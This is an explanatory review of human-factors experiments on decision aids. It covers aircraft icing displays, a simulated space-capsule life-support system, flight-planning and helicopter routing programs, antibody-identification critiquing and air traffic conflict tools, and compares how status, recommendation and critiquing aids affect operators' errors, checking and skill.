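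Pilots mostly find ice by looking for it, although they cannot always see the tail. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93 per cent of the 386 respondents gave visual checks as their main method. Bragg's team was designing a system to detect ice from its effect on how the aircraft flies, and had to choose whether the system would tell pilots where the ice was or what to do about it.

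One member of the team, Nadine Sarter, had tested both options. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave nine of 27 pilots a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the way ice shakes the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time.

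Pilots with a status or command display handled icing better than pilots without one when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came from the command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

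Bragg and colleagues report stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. At 70 per cent reliability, the overall rate would be about 39 per cent (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is higher than the rate without an aid. The aid would have to be right more than about 83 per cent of the time to reduce stalls. Even if pilots came to trust a better aid so completely that they stalled every time it was wrong, this threshold would rise only to about 85 per cent. These thresholds are rough because the report does not state how many approaches each percentage is based on.

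Published accounts disagree about what the command display contained. Bragg and colleagues say it gave only the response, whereas Manzey and colleagues say it also gave the location of the ice. If it gave only the response, the command group saw an instruction such as "pull back" without a diagnosis such as "ice on the tailplane", which pilots in the status group could compare with where the shaking seemed to come from. In that case, some of the extra harm may have come from the missing diagnosis, which a designer could easily add.

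### Choosing a target

Military researchers had compared the two kinds of aid a decade earlier. In an air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990), participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. The aid gave some participants status information about each target and others a recommended identification. The aid was sometimes wrong, and its errors hurt performance more among participants who received recommendations.

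Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, recount this experiment and a more detailed one by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Participants in the later experiment looked at a map of a battlefield, picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. The experimenters compared four aids:

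- a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them;
- a list of all the pairings in order of merit;
- the three best pairings;
- the single best pairing.

The first is a status aid, and the others recommend an action, each more firmly than the one before. Their advice was right 80 per cent of the time in one experimental condition and 60 per cent in the other.

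When the aids were right, participants chose more accurately, and the gain grew as the aid came closer to naming a single choice. Correct recommendations also made them faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three aids that made recommendations but not with the list of facts. The loss was greater at 80 per cent reliability than at 60 per cent, presumably because participants who rarely saw an error had less reason to look for one. Manzey and colleagues, summarizing the same experiment, add that the loss was largest when the aid named a single best choice.

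This is the clearest result in favour of status aids, but the aid tested only listed pairings with their distances. Participants had to work out the best pairing themselves, whether the list was good or bad. A diagnostic display that reads "probable internal bleeding" does give an answer. Designers may therefore learn more from the experiment about the danger of offering people a ready-made answer than about the danger of going beyond a diagnosis.

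### Three aids for a space capsule

Manzey and colleagues came closer to isolating the recommendation. They gave every aided participant the same diagnosis and varied only what came after it.

The participants, 56 engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Automatic controllers kept the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until something broke, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the matching repair from a menu, and control the affected part of the system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

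To see a tank level, a flow rate or a graph, the student had to click on it, and the reading then stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters could therefore log what each student checked and compare it with the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis. Most faults required two to four readings. For the most complex faults, the student also had to operate the controls and watch what happened.

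One group of 14 students had no aid. A second group had an aid that displayed a diagnosis. The third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and the students carried them out. The last group's aid displayed the diagnosis, listed the actions, and carried them out once the student confirmed them.

After a training day, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aids in the middle three. The aids diagnosed all 18 regular faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The experimenters had told the students that the aids were highly but not perfectly reliable and instructed them to check the diagnoses.

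| Results with the aid | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, recommendation and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular faults diagnosed correctly | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Average time to order the correct repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

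In the same three blocks, the unaided students diagnosed about 91 per cent of the faults correctly, so all three aids improved routine performance. But adding a recommendation to the diagnosis made almost no difference, as students with the first two aids took nearly the same time to order repairs and kept the oxygen within range about equally well.

Automating execution made more of a difference. The students whose aid carried out the actions reported the largest drop in workload, and their oxygen stayed in range for longer, as expected, because the aid was controlling it. They also ordered the right repair about eight seconds sooner, even though they had the same diagnosis as everyone else, so they evidently accepted it more quickly. On the most complex faults, they completed fewer of the necessary checks than the other groups, usually opening the readings but leaving out the control actions.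 Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students had got out of the habit of operating the controls because the aid did it for them during repairs.

Apart from that, the students checked well. On average they opened 93.5 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, and this share did not fall significantly over the three blocks. They looked less and less at readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort.

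Even so, 18 of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students found the true cause of the same fault. The proportion who followed it did not differ significantly between the aids. This is unexpected, because pooled results from many experiments support the lumberjack effect. With only 14 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 or 30 percentage points. The study does show that an aid can cause many commission errors without recommending any action.

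An aid that recommends actions can also diagnose a fault correctly and then propose the wrong remedy, which an aid that stops at the diagnosis cannot do. The experiment did not test this danger, because its aids' wrong recommendations followed from wrong diagnoses.

### Working by hand again

In the last block, the experimenters took the aids away. Students in all three aided groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster, so two hours of receiving diagnoses from an aid had not noticeably harmed their ability to make their own. They had probably kept practising, because to confirm a diagnosis they had to open much the same readings as someone working without an aid. Operators who accept diagnoses unchecked would not get that practice.

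Students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse at controlling the system by hand in the last block than in the first, as measured by how long they kept the oxygen in range. Students who had carried out the actions themselves, whether or not the aid recommended them, did better. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two groups that had acted themselves, and they call the evidence weak. They also warn that an experiment lasting a few hours may understate the loss of skill.

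An earlier study with nearly the same task suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. Participants with the second aid coped better when it broke down completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. They could not start the repair sooner by agreeing quickly, because the veto period had a fixed length, whereas in Manzey's experiment the repair began as soon as the student confirmed it. The way an aid asks for approval may therefore affect how much operators check its diagnoses as much as its stage of automation does. However, Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the earlier result hard to interpret.

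### Looking without taking in

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened all of them, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. In the logs, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

Either the 11 students had noticed the contradiction and accepted the aid's diagnosis anyway, or they had looked at the readings without absorbing them. To find out which, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students and only the aid that carried out the actions. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what each one had shown.

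This time, only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. They would have seen a normal flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have misread the display or misremembered it a moment later, much as Mosier's pilots recalled cues that had never appeared. Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble. But the 77 had a better reason to remember the readings, since they had noticed something odd about them.

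Skitka concluded from her written scenarios that people seldom see a conflict and then side with the computer. Manzey's results support that conclusion, but not Skitka's inference that commission errors must therefore come from failing to look. A display that draws the operator's eyes to the gauges would not be enough for someone who looks at them without taking them in. Similarly, a hospital log showing that a doctor opened the test results does not show that she considered them. These four students fit neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias, because they consulted the evidence without knowing what it showed, which also makes their errors harder to call negligence.

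The second experiment also tested whether people learn from an aid's mistakes. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in a row before the final error.

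Among students in the longer session, a single early failure sharply reduced stated trust in the aid, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students checked more thoroughly throughout, opening 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen a failure. Letting trainees experience a failure therefore looks more promising than ordering them to verify, which had no reliable effect in Skitka's study. But the final test came within about two hours of the early failure, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last through a year of faultless service.

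### A person, an aid and the two together

If the operator is supposed to catch the aid's errors, the two together should be more accurate than the aid alone. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) compared the operator and aid working together with the operator alone and the aid alone, on a task that involved only assessment.

The analysis covered 126 of the 128 people recruited online. Each participant steered a ship on a screen that showed six other ships. One of these was hostile and either closed in on the participant's ship (*hunting*) or copied its movements to stay at a steady distance (*shadowing*). About a quarter of all the ships' moves were random. The participant made between five and 35 moves, watched how the other ships responded, and then named the hostile ship and its behaviour. The first eight trials had no aid, the next 16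 had one and the last two had none.

From the sixth move onwards, the aid highlighted the ship whose movements best fitted one of the hostile patterns. It was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants scored roughly 75 per cent with the aid and 50 per cent without it, and needed about 16 moves instead of 20. Even with its help, they were less accurate than the aid alone.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because participants had to name both the ship and its behaviour, while the highlight marked only a ship. When they chose the right ship, they also named the right behaviour 93 per cent of the time. For the ship alone, they would have scored about 81 per cent (75 ÷ 0.93), which is still below 87 per cent.

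The rest of the gap comes from when participants chose to disagree with the aid. They chose the highlighted ship on 87 per cent of aided trials and on 71 per cent of those where the highlight was wrong, which implies that they rejected it on about 11 per cent of the trials where it was right. In every 100 trials, they would have discarded about nine correct answers and corrected at most four wrong ones. Leaving the decision with the operator therefore reduced accuracy. The result might differ for experts, because these participants were novices who got the task wrong half the time without the aid.

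The 71 per cent figure is higher than the share of Manzey's students who followed a wrong diagnosis, and slightly higher than the share of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed, although the highlight was not an instruction to act. The comparison is loose because Skitka's students had gauges they knew to be accurate, whereas Patton's participants had only ambiguous movements, and the movements that misled the aid could have misled them too.

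For half of the participants, the aid also showed its reason, such as the number of recent moves on which a ship had been shadowing them. These participants reported more trust in the aid, but they were not significantly more accurate and followed wrong highlights about as often as the other participants. The first explanation slowed them down, so they probably read it. Patton and colleagues think that keeping track of six moving ships may have left participants too little capacity to use the explanations.

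Accuracy in the final two trials, which participants completed without the aid, was significantly lower than in the first eight. Participants had apparently not used the aided trials to learn the task. They may also have got into the habit of deciding too soon. They made about 17 moves in these two trials, compared with an average of 20 across all unaided trials, and participants who made more moves tended to be more accurate. If they were deciding too soon, some of the drop in accuracy came from impatience rather than a lack of skill, and a reminder to collect more evidence might have reversed it. Two trials per person are too few to settle this, and no group worked unaided throughout.

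### What a recommendation adds to a diagnosis

A pilot who is told that there is ice on the tailplane still has to work out what to do. Bragg and colleagues count saving the crew this step as a benefit of command displays. But the step also gives the pilot another chance to catch a mistaken diagnosis, because planning a recovery gives the pilot a reason to consider whether the aircraft is behaving as it would with ice on the tail.

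Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that a recommendation includes a value judgement. An aid that only reports information does not rank the possible actions, so the operator continues to weigh them. An operator who receives a recommendation may stop weighing them and may stop looking for options the aid has not offered. Suppose the aid on the ward correctly diagnoses internal bleeding and recommends a large volume of fluid, which is dangerous for this patient because his heart is failing. The advice is wrong because the programmers weighed the risks for a typical patient. If the aid had reported only the diagnosis, the doctor would have had to choose the treatment herself and take the patient's heart into account.

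The main objection to this distinction is that a confident diagnosis often determines the response, in which case an aid that supplies the diagnosis has in effect made the decision. Once a pilot believes that the tailplane has stalled, the training manual gives the response. Each fault in Manzey's capsule had its own repair order, and in Patton's task, naming the hostile ship was the decision. Even in Crocoll and Coury's experiment, the "recommendation" identified the aircraft, which many people would call an assessment.

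Manzey's commission errors fit this objection well. The icing experiment fits it less well, because wrong information did more harm on the command display even though the location of the ice nearly determined the response. Time pressure may explain the difference. The pilots were close to the ground in a shaking aircraft and could save seconds by following the display, while Manzey's students could take half a minute to read the data. From Bragg and colleagues' description, the command display may also have omitted the diagnosis.

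The distinction between status and command should therefore matter most when the diagnosis leaves several reasonable actions open. A doctor who knows that a patient is bleeding may still have to choose between operating now and waiting for a scan, and a recommendation then replaces much more of her judgement than it would if only one treatment were possible. These experiments provide little evidence on such cases because most used tasks with one correct answer, so that the experimenters could score the responses.

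These studies also tend not to separate two features of an aid: whether it concerns the situation or the response, and whether it gives a single answer. Rovira's status aid left the answer open, while Manzey's named one cause. An experiment could separate these features by comparing four aids that offer, respectively, one diagnosis, several possible diagnoses, one action and several possible actions. If people made as many errors with a single diagnosis as with a single action, designers would do better to focus on displaying alternatives than on whether an aid supports assessment or decision.

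Researchers give designers different advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high level if necessary, but keep the automation of decisions moderate unless the aid is extremely reliable. The results from the capsule and the ships cast doubt on the first half of that advice when the analysis ends in a single confident conclusion. Bragg and colleagues would choose the display to suit the situation. They think a command display may be better when a pilot must react at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. These criteria can conflict, since a stall near the ground is urgent and a wrong response to it can kill everyone on board.

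An aid can also help the operator earlier, before there is a conclusion to accept or reject. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared recommendations with *continuous support*, which assists pilots as they work towards a decision. In the study, 32 professional pilots handled diversions, in which an aircraft has to land somewhere other than its planned destination. Continuous support helped them reason forward from the situation and consider options beyond those in the system, though this forward reasoning could be disrupted. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. Their comments suggested that designers should focus less on recommending an airport and more on helping pilots gather information quickly.

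## Flight-planning aids that propose a plan or check the pilot's

A pilot who has to fly around a storm can usually choose among several reasonable routes. A wide detour is safer, but it burns more fuel and makes the passengers late. Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with one right answer, so flight planning is a better way to study how a computer's solution affects a person's own judgement.

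In the early 1990s, Philip Smith of Ohio State University and his colleagues built a flight-planning program and tested it with airline pilots. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report to NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the experiment. All the pilots had the same weather data, but the experimenters varied how much of the planning the computer did and how early it offered a route.

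### Brittleness and cooperation

A program is *brittle* if it does well on the cases its designers had in mind and fails, sometimes badly, on others. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) lists several causes. Designers can't foresee every situation. They may also deliberately simplify the task to save time or money, misjudge how their program will behave, or make a mistake building it. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, on the assumption that the person will notice when the program goes wrong.

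The planner's one known weakness was that it treated weather forecasts as certain, as Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) explain in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. It counted a route close beside a forecast thunderstorm as clear, although the storm might grow or move. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, so they had the knowledge to catch a poor route. A modern planner could work with several possible forecasts, which would fix this fault but not others.

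Smith's team called their program *cooperative*, which in this literature means that an aid serves a goal the operator is still pursuing. They contrasted it with Diverter, a 1990 program for choosing another airport when a flight cannot land as planned. Diverter scored the possible airports and recommended the highest-scoring one. Pilots could change the weight of each factor in the score, but could not add factors that the program left out, such as passengers' connecting flights.

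An aid can cooperate even if it leads the conversation. Smith and his colleagues cite a study of a university computing centre, where people were dissatisfied with advisers who controlled the discussion. In another study, experts who helped people search for publications also mostly controlled the discussion, but their clients were quite happy. Those experts used their control to find out what the client was looking for, which may be why the clients didn't resent it.

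### Three versions of the planner

The 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each used one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version.

In the *sketching* version, the pilot drew a route by clicking navigation points in turn on a map. The computer then worked out the best altitudes, the arrival time and the remaining fuel. In the *on-request* version, the pilot could also set a destination and the worst turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer would find the shortest route within those limits. The *automatic* version had all of these tools and, as soon as the case began, also displayed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

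Every pilot planned the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many pilots out of ten made a particular choice on each flight.

| Flight | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago | The computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | A southern route, against the wind | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
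| Albuquerque to New Orleans | A northern route like the computer's | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms, but most of those who sketched their own route kept further away from it. Layton and colleagues attribute this to drawing the route. At one navigation point, a pilot who was sketching had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going until he was well past the storm. He zoomed in, saw that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots with a ready-made route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the weather. Half of those given a route automatically never displayed the network of airways that would have shown them the alternatives.

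Both routes were acceptable, so the computer's proposal did no harm here. The researchers had predicted that proposals would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised that this flight would show it. They admit that they, like the pilots in the automatic group, had overlooked the doubtful forecast.

The flight from Oakland shows where the computer was useful. Pilots could pass the storm on either side at about the same distance, but the southern side had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display.

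### The poor proposal

The experimenters chose the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, which used real weather data, because the program would handle it badly. Thunderstorms covered a wide area and were changing unpredictably. When asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, the computer found one to the east, through a gap between two severe storms that could merge. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer found a more sensible route to the west.

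Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted the eastern route, compared with one of the ten sketchers. Smith and colleagues stress that the automatic design led to four times as many poor choices. But with only ten pilots in each group, a gap at least this wide would appear about 30 per cent of the time even if the versions made no difference. The experiment provides stronger evidence of how pilots came to accept the poor route than of how often they would do so.

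The pilots in the automatic group still considered alternatives to the computer's route. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the on-request group. One of the nine drew a western route, found moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight, and went back to the computer's route. Afterwards, he told the experimenters that he would prefer to go west.

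Several pilots ruled out the alternative on a single criterion, forecast turbulence, and then accepted the computer's proposal by default, without examining it as critically. The program had selected the eastern route because no turbulence was forecast along it, so the proposal was bound to do well on that criterion. The display of forecast turbulence could not show the real danger, that the forecast might be wrong.

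Layton and colleagues therefore object to explaining such errors as "overreliance". The word implies that pilots stopped thinking, and a designer can't tell from it what to change. If the errors occur because pilots never look closely at the leg beside the storm, a designer can make them examine that leg.

They also argue that a person who does more of the work can still arrive at a bad solution. One sketcher chose the eastern route without help from the computer. At each navigation point he picked the next leg that looked furthest from the nearby storms, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said later that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route required.

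The automatic proposals saved some pilots a little fuel and time on one flight and led others into danger on another. Airlines could not weigh these savings against the danger from these results alone, because the experimenters deliberately included a case on which the program failed. Such cases might be much rarer in service, but might also do more harm.

### What the pilot no longer examines

The Cheyenne flight also tests whether pilots reject a bad route that the computer proposes. Nine of the ten sketchers avoided the eastern route when nobody had suggested it, but only six in ten pilots rejected it when the computer proposed it. People who can solve a problem well by themselves may be less able to spot a wrong solution, because they examine different things when a solution is already on the screen.

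Smith's 1997 paper also covers 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress. Smith concludes that a recommendation given early in a person's work on a problem affects how they assess the situation and compare the options. A poor recommendation can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

It is not clear from the pilots' choices how much it matters that the computer proposes a route early. The on-request group could study the weather before they asked for a route, yet they took the computer's route from Portland as often as the automatic group did, and the poor route to San Antonio almost as often. One of them had already decided to go north from Portland when he asked, and he accepted the computer's route because it looked like "about what I would have in mind". But he had never had to choose the leg beside the storm. Forming a rough opinion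 first may give pilots little protection against a route that is dangerous in its details.

However, other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. Pilots in the on-request group set their own limits on turbulence and rain, so on the Cheyenne flight some saw the western route first. Pilots in the automatic group had also received two sound proposals before the poor one, which may have made them more trusting.

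Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared two ways of presenting the same computer analysis to pilots. Eight helicopter pilots flew between targets in a simulator while avoiding bad weather. A program checked a grid of about 20,000 possible turning points and calculated, for each one, whether a route through it would avoid the weather and how much distance it would add. One display used these results to draw a single recommended route. Another used them to show the range of possible routes and left the choice to the pilot. A baseline display showed only the positions of the helicopter, the targets and the weather.

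The program could consider only routes with at most one turn between targets. The experimenters deliberately set this limit low so that pilots could easily think of a route beyond it, and they included situations that the program could not handle properly. Pilots found the best solution in only 6 of 16 such situations with the single recommendation, compared with 14 of 16 with either of the other displays.

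Eight pilots are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the comparison is useful because both aids used the same calculations and had the same blind spot. The harm came from presenting a single ready-made answer. Showing a range of routes avoided that harm, though it did no better than the plain display in these situations.

The helicopter pilots still preferred the display with the recommendation, particularly in the situations where it misled them. Smith's pilots were enthusiastic too, and one praised the planner by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility." An airline that chose its aids by pilots' preference could easily pick the one that most weakened their judgement.

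Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could present the best route on each side of a storm. The pilot would then have to compare them, and might ask which would be safer if the forecast was wrong. They warn that pilots may consider only the routes on offer and miss a better one. The flight from Albuquerque shows why pilots also need to be able to build their own routes. A northern route was shorter, but the storm was drifting that way. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, accepting about 2 per cent more fuel and three extra minutes in return for a wider margin. There was no objective way to say which choice was right, so a program that chose the route would have taken over the pilot's judgement of how much fuel and time the wider margin was worth, as well as the calculations.

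### An aid that checks the operator's solution

A critiquing aid lets the operator work first, then comments on the solution, whether partial or finished. In a general introduction to such programs, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, says they are well suited to open-ended work, where giving a program complete knowledge is impractical, and to users who are unwilling to give up the decision.

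A critiquing program can work with less knowledge than a planning program because finding a fault in a solution is often easier than producing a good one. A program whose only rule was a minimum distance from any severe storm could not plan a flight to San Antonio, but it could warn a pilot who drew a route through the gap between the two storms. Layton and colleagues propose such a warning for routes that pass too close to a developing problem.

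The program would still be brittle. If its rule left out some danger, such as ice, it would give no warning, and the pilot might take that to mean the plan was safe. This would be an omission error like those in Skitka's cockpit experiment, except that the pilot would already have worked on the problem and had a chance to notice the ice.

Critiquing programs can also make false objections, which may lead the operator to give up a correct answer. But the operator at least has an answer and reasons for it to weigh against the objection.

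### Finding antibodies in blood

The best-known test of critiquing comes from transfusion medicine. Before a patient receives blood, a laboratory checks whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A medical technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose surface markers are known. A reaction suggests an antibody to one of the markers on those cells. If a sample does not react, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies to the markers it carries. Some patients have more than one antibody, and some antibodies react weakly, so the technologist can reach a plausible but wrong answer.

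In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing program on such cases with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the program made fewer misdiagnoses. If the program had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance fewer than five times in a million.

This is good evidence that critiquing can improve accuracy. But the probability does not measure how large the improvement was, and the combined result for four cases can hide what happened on a case beyond the program's knowledge. That case would be the most revealing, because it would show whether technologists still caught what the program missed.

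The comparison with unaided work also doesn't show whether critiquing is better than proposing an answer, because a program that displayed its own diagnosis might have reduced errors too. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter would have to give the same advice to one group before they reached their own answers and to another group afterward, and include some cases where the advice was wrong. Neither the antibody study nor the flight-planning study did this.

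### Accuracy and practice

Supporters of critiquing hope that it will keep the results accurate and the operator in practice. They argue that the operator stays in practice by doing the whole task every time, and may also learn from the criticisms. Some of the same researchers used this approach for teaching. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science*, by Miller, Smith and colleagues, describes a tutor that lets students solve real antibody cases, detects their errors and coaches them when they have difficulty.

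A student, however, knows that the purpose is to learn. An experienced technologist at the end of a shift may submit a hasty answer and rely on the program to catch any mistakes, much as airline crews came to rely on takeoff warnings.

Some invented figures show why a laboratory might not notice that a technologist has become careless. Suppose that, working alone, she gets 20 of every 100 cases wrong. The program detects 80 per cent of her errors, and she corrects nine-tenths of those, so she corrects about 14 and leaves about six. If she becomes careless and gets 40 cases wrong, she corrects about 29 and leaves about 11, which is still far fewer than the 20 she left before the laboratory bought the program. But if the program breaks down, or if there is a run of cases it does not cover, she will leave about 40 errors in every 100 cases, twice as many as she did before the laboratory had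 the program.

So critiquing could keep the joint result accurate while the operator's own work deteriorated. The laboratory could detect this, because the technologist enters an answer before she receives any advice, and a supervisor could track the accuracy of those first answers over the months. If an aid proposes a diagnosis at once, the supervisor has no first answer to record. But people may give worse answers when they expect a check than they would alone, so the surest test is to turn the program off now and then.

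A checker is also more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the person. Smith and his colleagues cite an experiment in which people made simulated share purchases with the help of a computer adviser. When people understood how the adviser reached its conclusions, the joint results were better if the person and the computer used different methods than if they used the same one. A critiquing aid that reasons differently from the operator is likely to catch more mistakes than one that repeats the operator's reasoning, but the operator must understand it well enough to judge its objections.

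Working out an answer before getting advice also takes more effort. On the flight to San Antonio, two of the sketchers each made six attempts at a route before settling on one, and in a real cockpit they would have had other things to do. A pilot whose aircraft is stalling has no time to draft a response for a computer to review.

The program can also criticize a plan too late. If it waits for a finished plan, the pilot may have to discard several minutes' work, or may already have passed the best place to turn. Commenting on each leg as the pilot draws it would save time, but if only two legs are possible, objecting to one in effect recommends the other before the pilot has had much chance to judge it unaided.

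## Aircraft conflicts: highlighting them or resolving them

An aid can also point to the part of a situation that needs a judgement and leave that judgement to the operator, without proposing or criticizing a plan. Air traffic controllers already have such tools. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), the tools now in use predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts between aircraft, but do not suggest how to resolve them. No system in operation makes the controller's decisions.

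Designers could relieve controllers of more work by letting the computer resolve conflicts as well as highlight them. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have compared the two designs in a simulator.

### What the controller has to judge

SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* (2025), an article on an aviation safety website, defines a *conflict* as a predicted convergence of aircraft that would violate minimum separation. Between airports, that minimum is usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict only if they will be inside both limits at once, so their paths can safely cross if one is 1,000 feet above the other.

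When two aircraft are at the same altitude, the controller has to project both paths and judge how close the aircraft will come. Suppose both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on paths that cross at right angles, and one will reach the crossing 30 seconds before the other. They will be closest when the leader is 2 miles past the crossing and the follower is 2 miles short of it. They will then be about 2.8 miles apart (√(2² + 2²)), so they are in conflict. If the gap is a full minute, the closest distance is about 5.7 miles and the controller can leave them alone. The aircraft are in conflict if the gap is less than about 53 seconds, which is hard to judge by eye when both are still 40 miles from the crossing.

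The controller also has to find the pairs that need this judgement. Eight aircraft make 28 possible pairs, though most are at different altitudes or flying apart. Searching for candidate pairs is monitoring, projecting their paths is assessment, and choosing whether and how to intervene is the decision.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the FAA, describes two tools that American controllers had at the time. Conflict Alert projected each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead, and made the labels of a conflicting pair flash on the radar screen. Conflict Probe also used flight plans to predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It showed the number of predicted conflicts on a second screen, which a controller working alone in heavy traffic might hardly look at. The FAA wanted to bring Conflict Probe to the radar screen,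 but controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts, and the agency worried that the false alerts would be distracting.

### The two aids

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students, half with each aid. The students watched a map of a block of airspace that typically held eight aircraft. They accepted each aircraft as it arrived and handed it off as it left. To prevent a conflict, they clicked on both aircraft, and one of the two then climbed 1,000 feet. If the pair was not in conflict, the student heard an alert and neither aircraft climbed.

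The *highlighting aid* coloured every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would conflict and others would narrowly miss each other. The experimenters told the students this and left them to judge which pairs needed action.

The *resolving aid* sent a climb command to one aircraft in a conflicting pair as soon as the student had accepted both aircraft, then recorded the action in a log on a second screen. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale.

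The three half-hour sessions included 30 conflicts and 18 near-misses. Both aids handled 24 of the conflicts correctly and failed on the same six, which the highlighting aid left uncoloured and the resolving aid left unresolved. The students had to find these six themselves.

| Measure | Result | Size of difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve a conflict the aid had missed | 12.1 seconds longer with the resolving aid | 0.46 |
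| Share of missed conflicts that students caught | No significant difference | – |
| False alarms on near-misses | More with the highlighting aid | 0.63 |
| Trust in the aid | Higher with the resolving aid | 0.95 |
| Workload and engagement | Slightly higher with the highlighting aid, but not significantly | – |
| Fatigue | No significant difference | – |

An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds. That is about a third of the minimum separation, so the delay could matter when a controller notices a conflict late. It would matter much less if the controller noticed the conflict ten minutes ahead. The response times cover only the conflicts that students resolved. The difference in how many they resolved would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that students responded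 faster with the highlighting aid, but not that they caught more of its failures.

The false alarms are a drawback of the highlighting aid. In real traffic, an unnecessary climb uses fuel, requires a radio call, and could put the aircraft in the path of another. The colour may have made students more suspicious of pairs that would have passed safely. Students with the resolving aid had less reason to intervene in near-misses, since they expected the computer to handle any pair that needed it.

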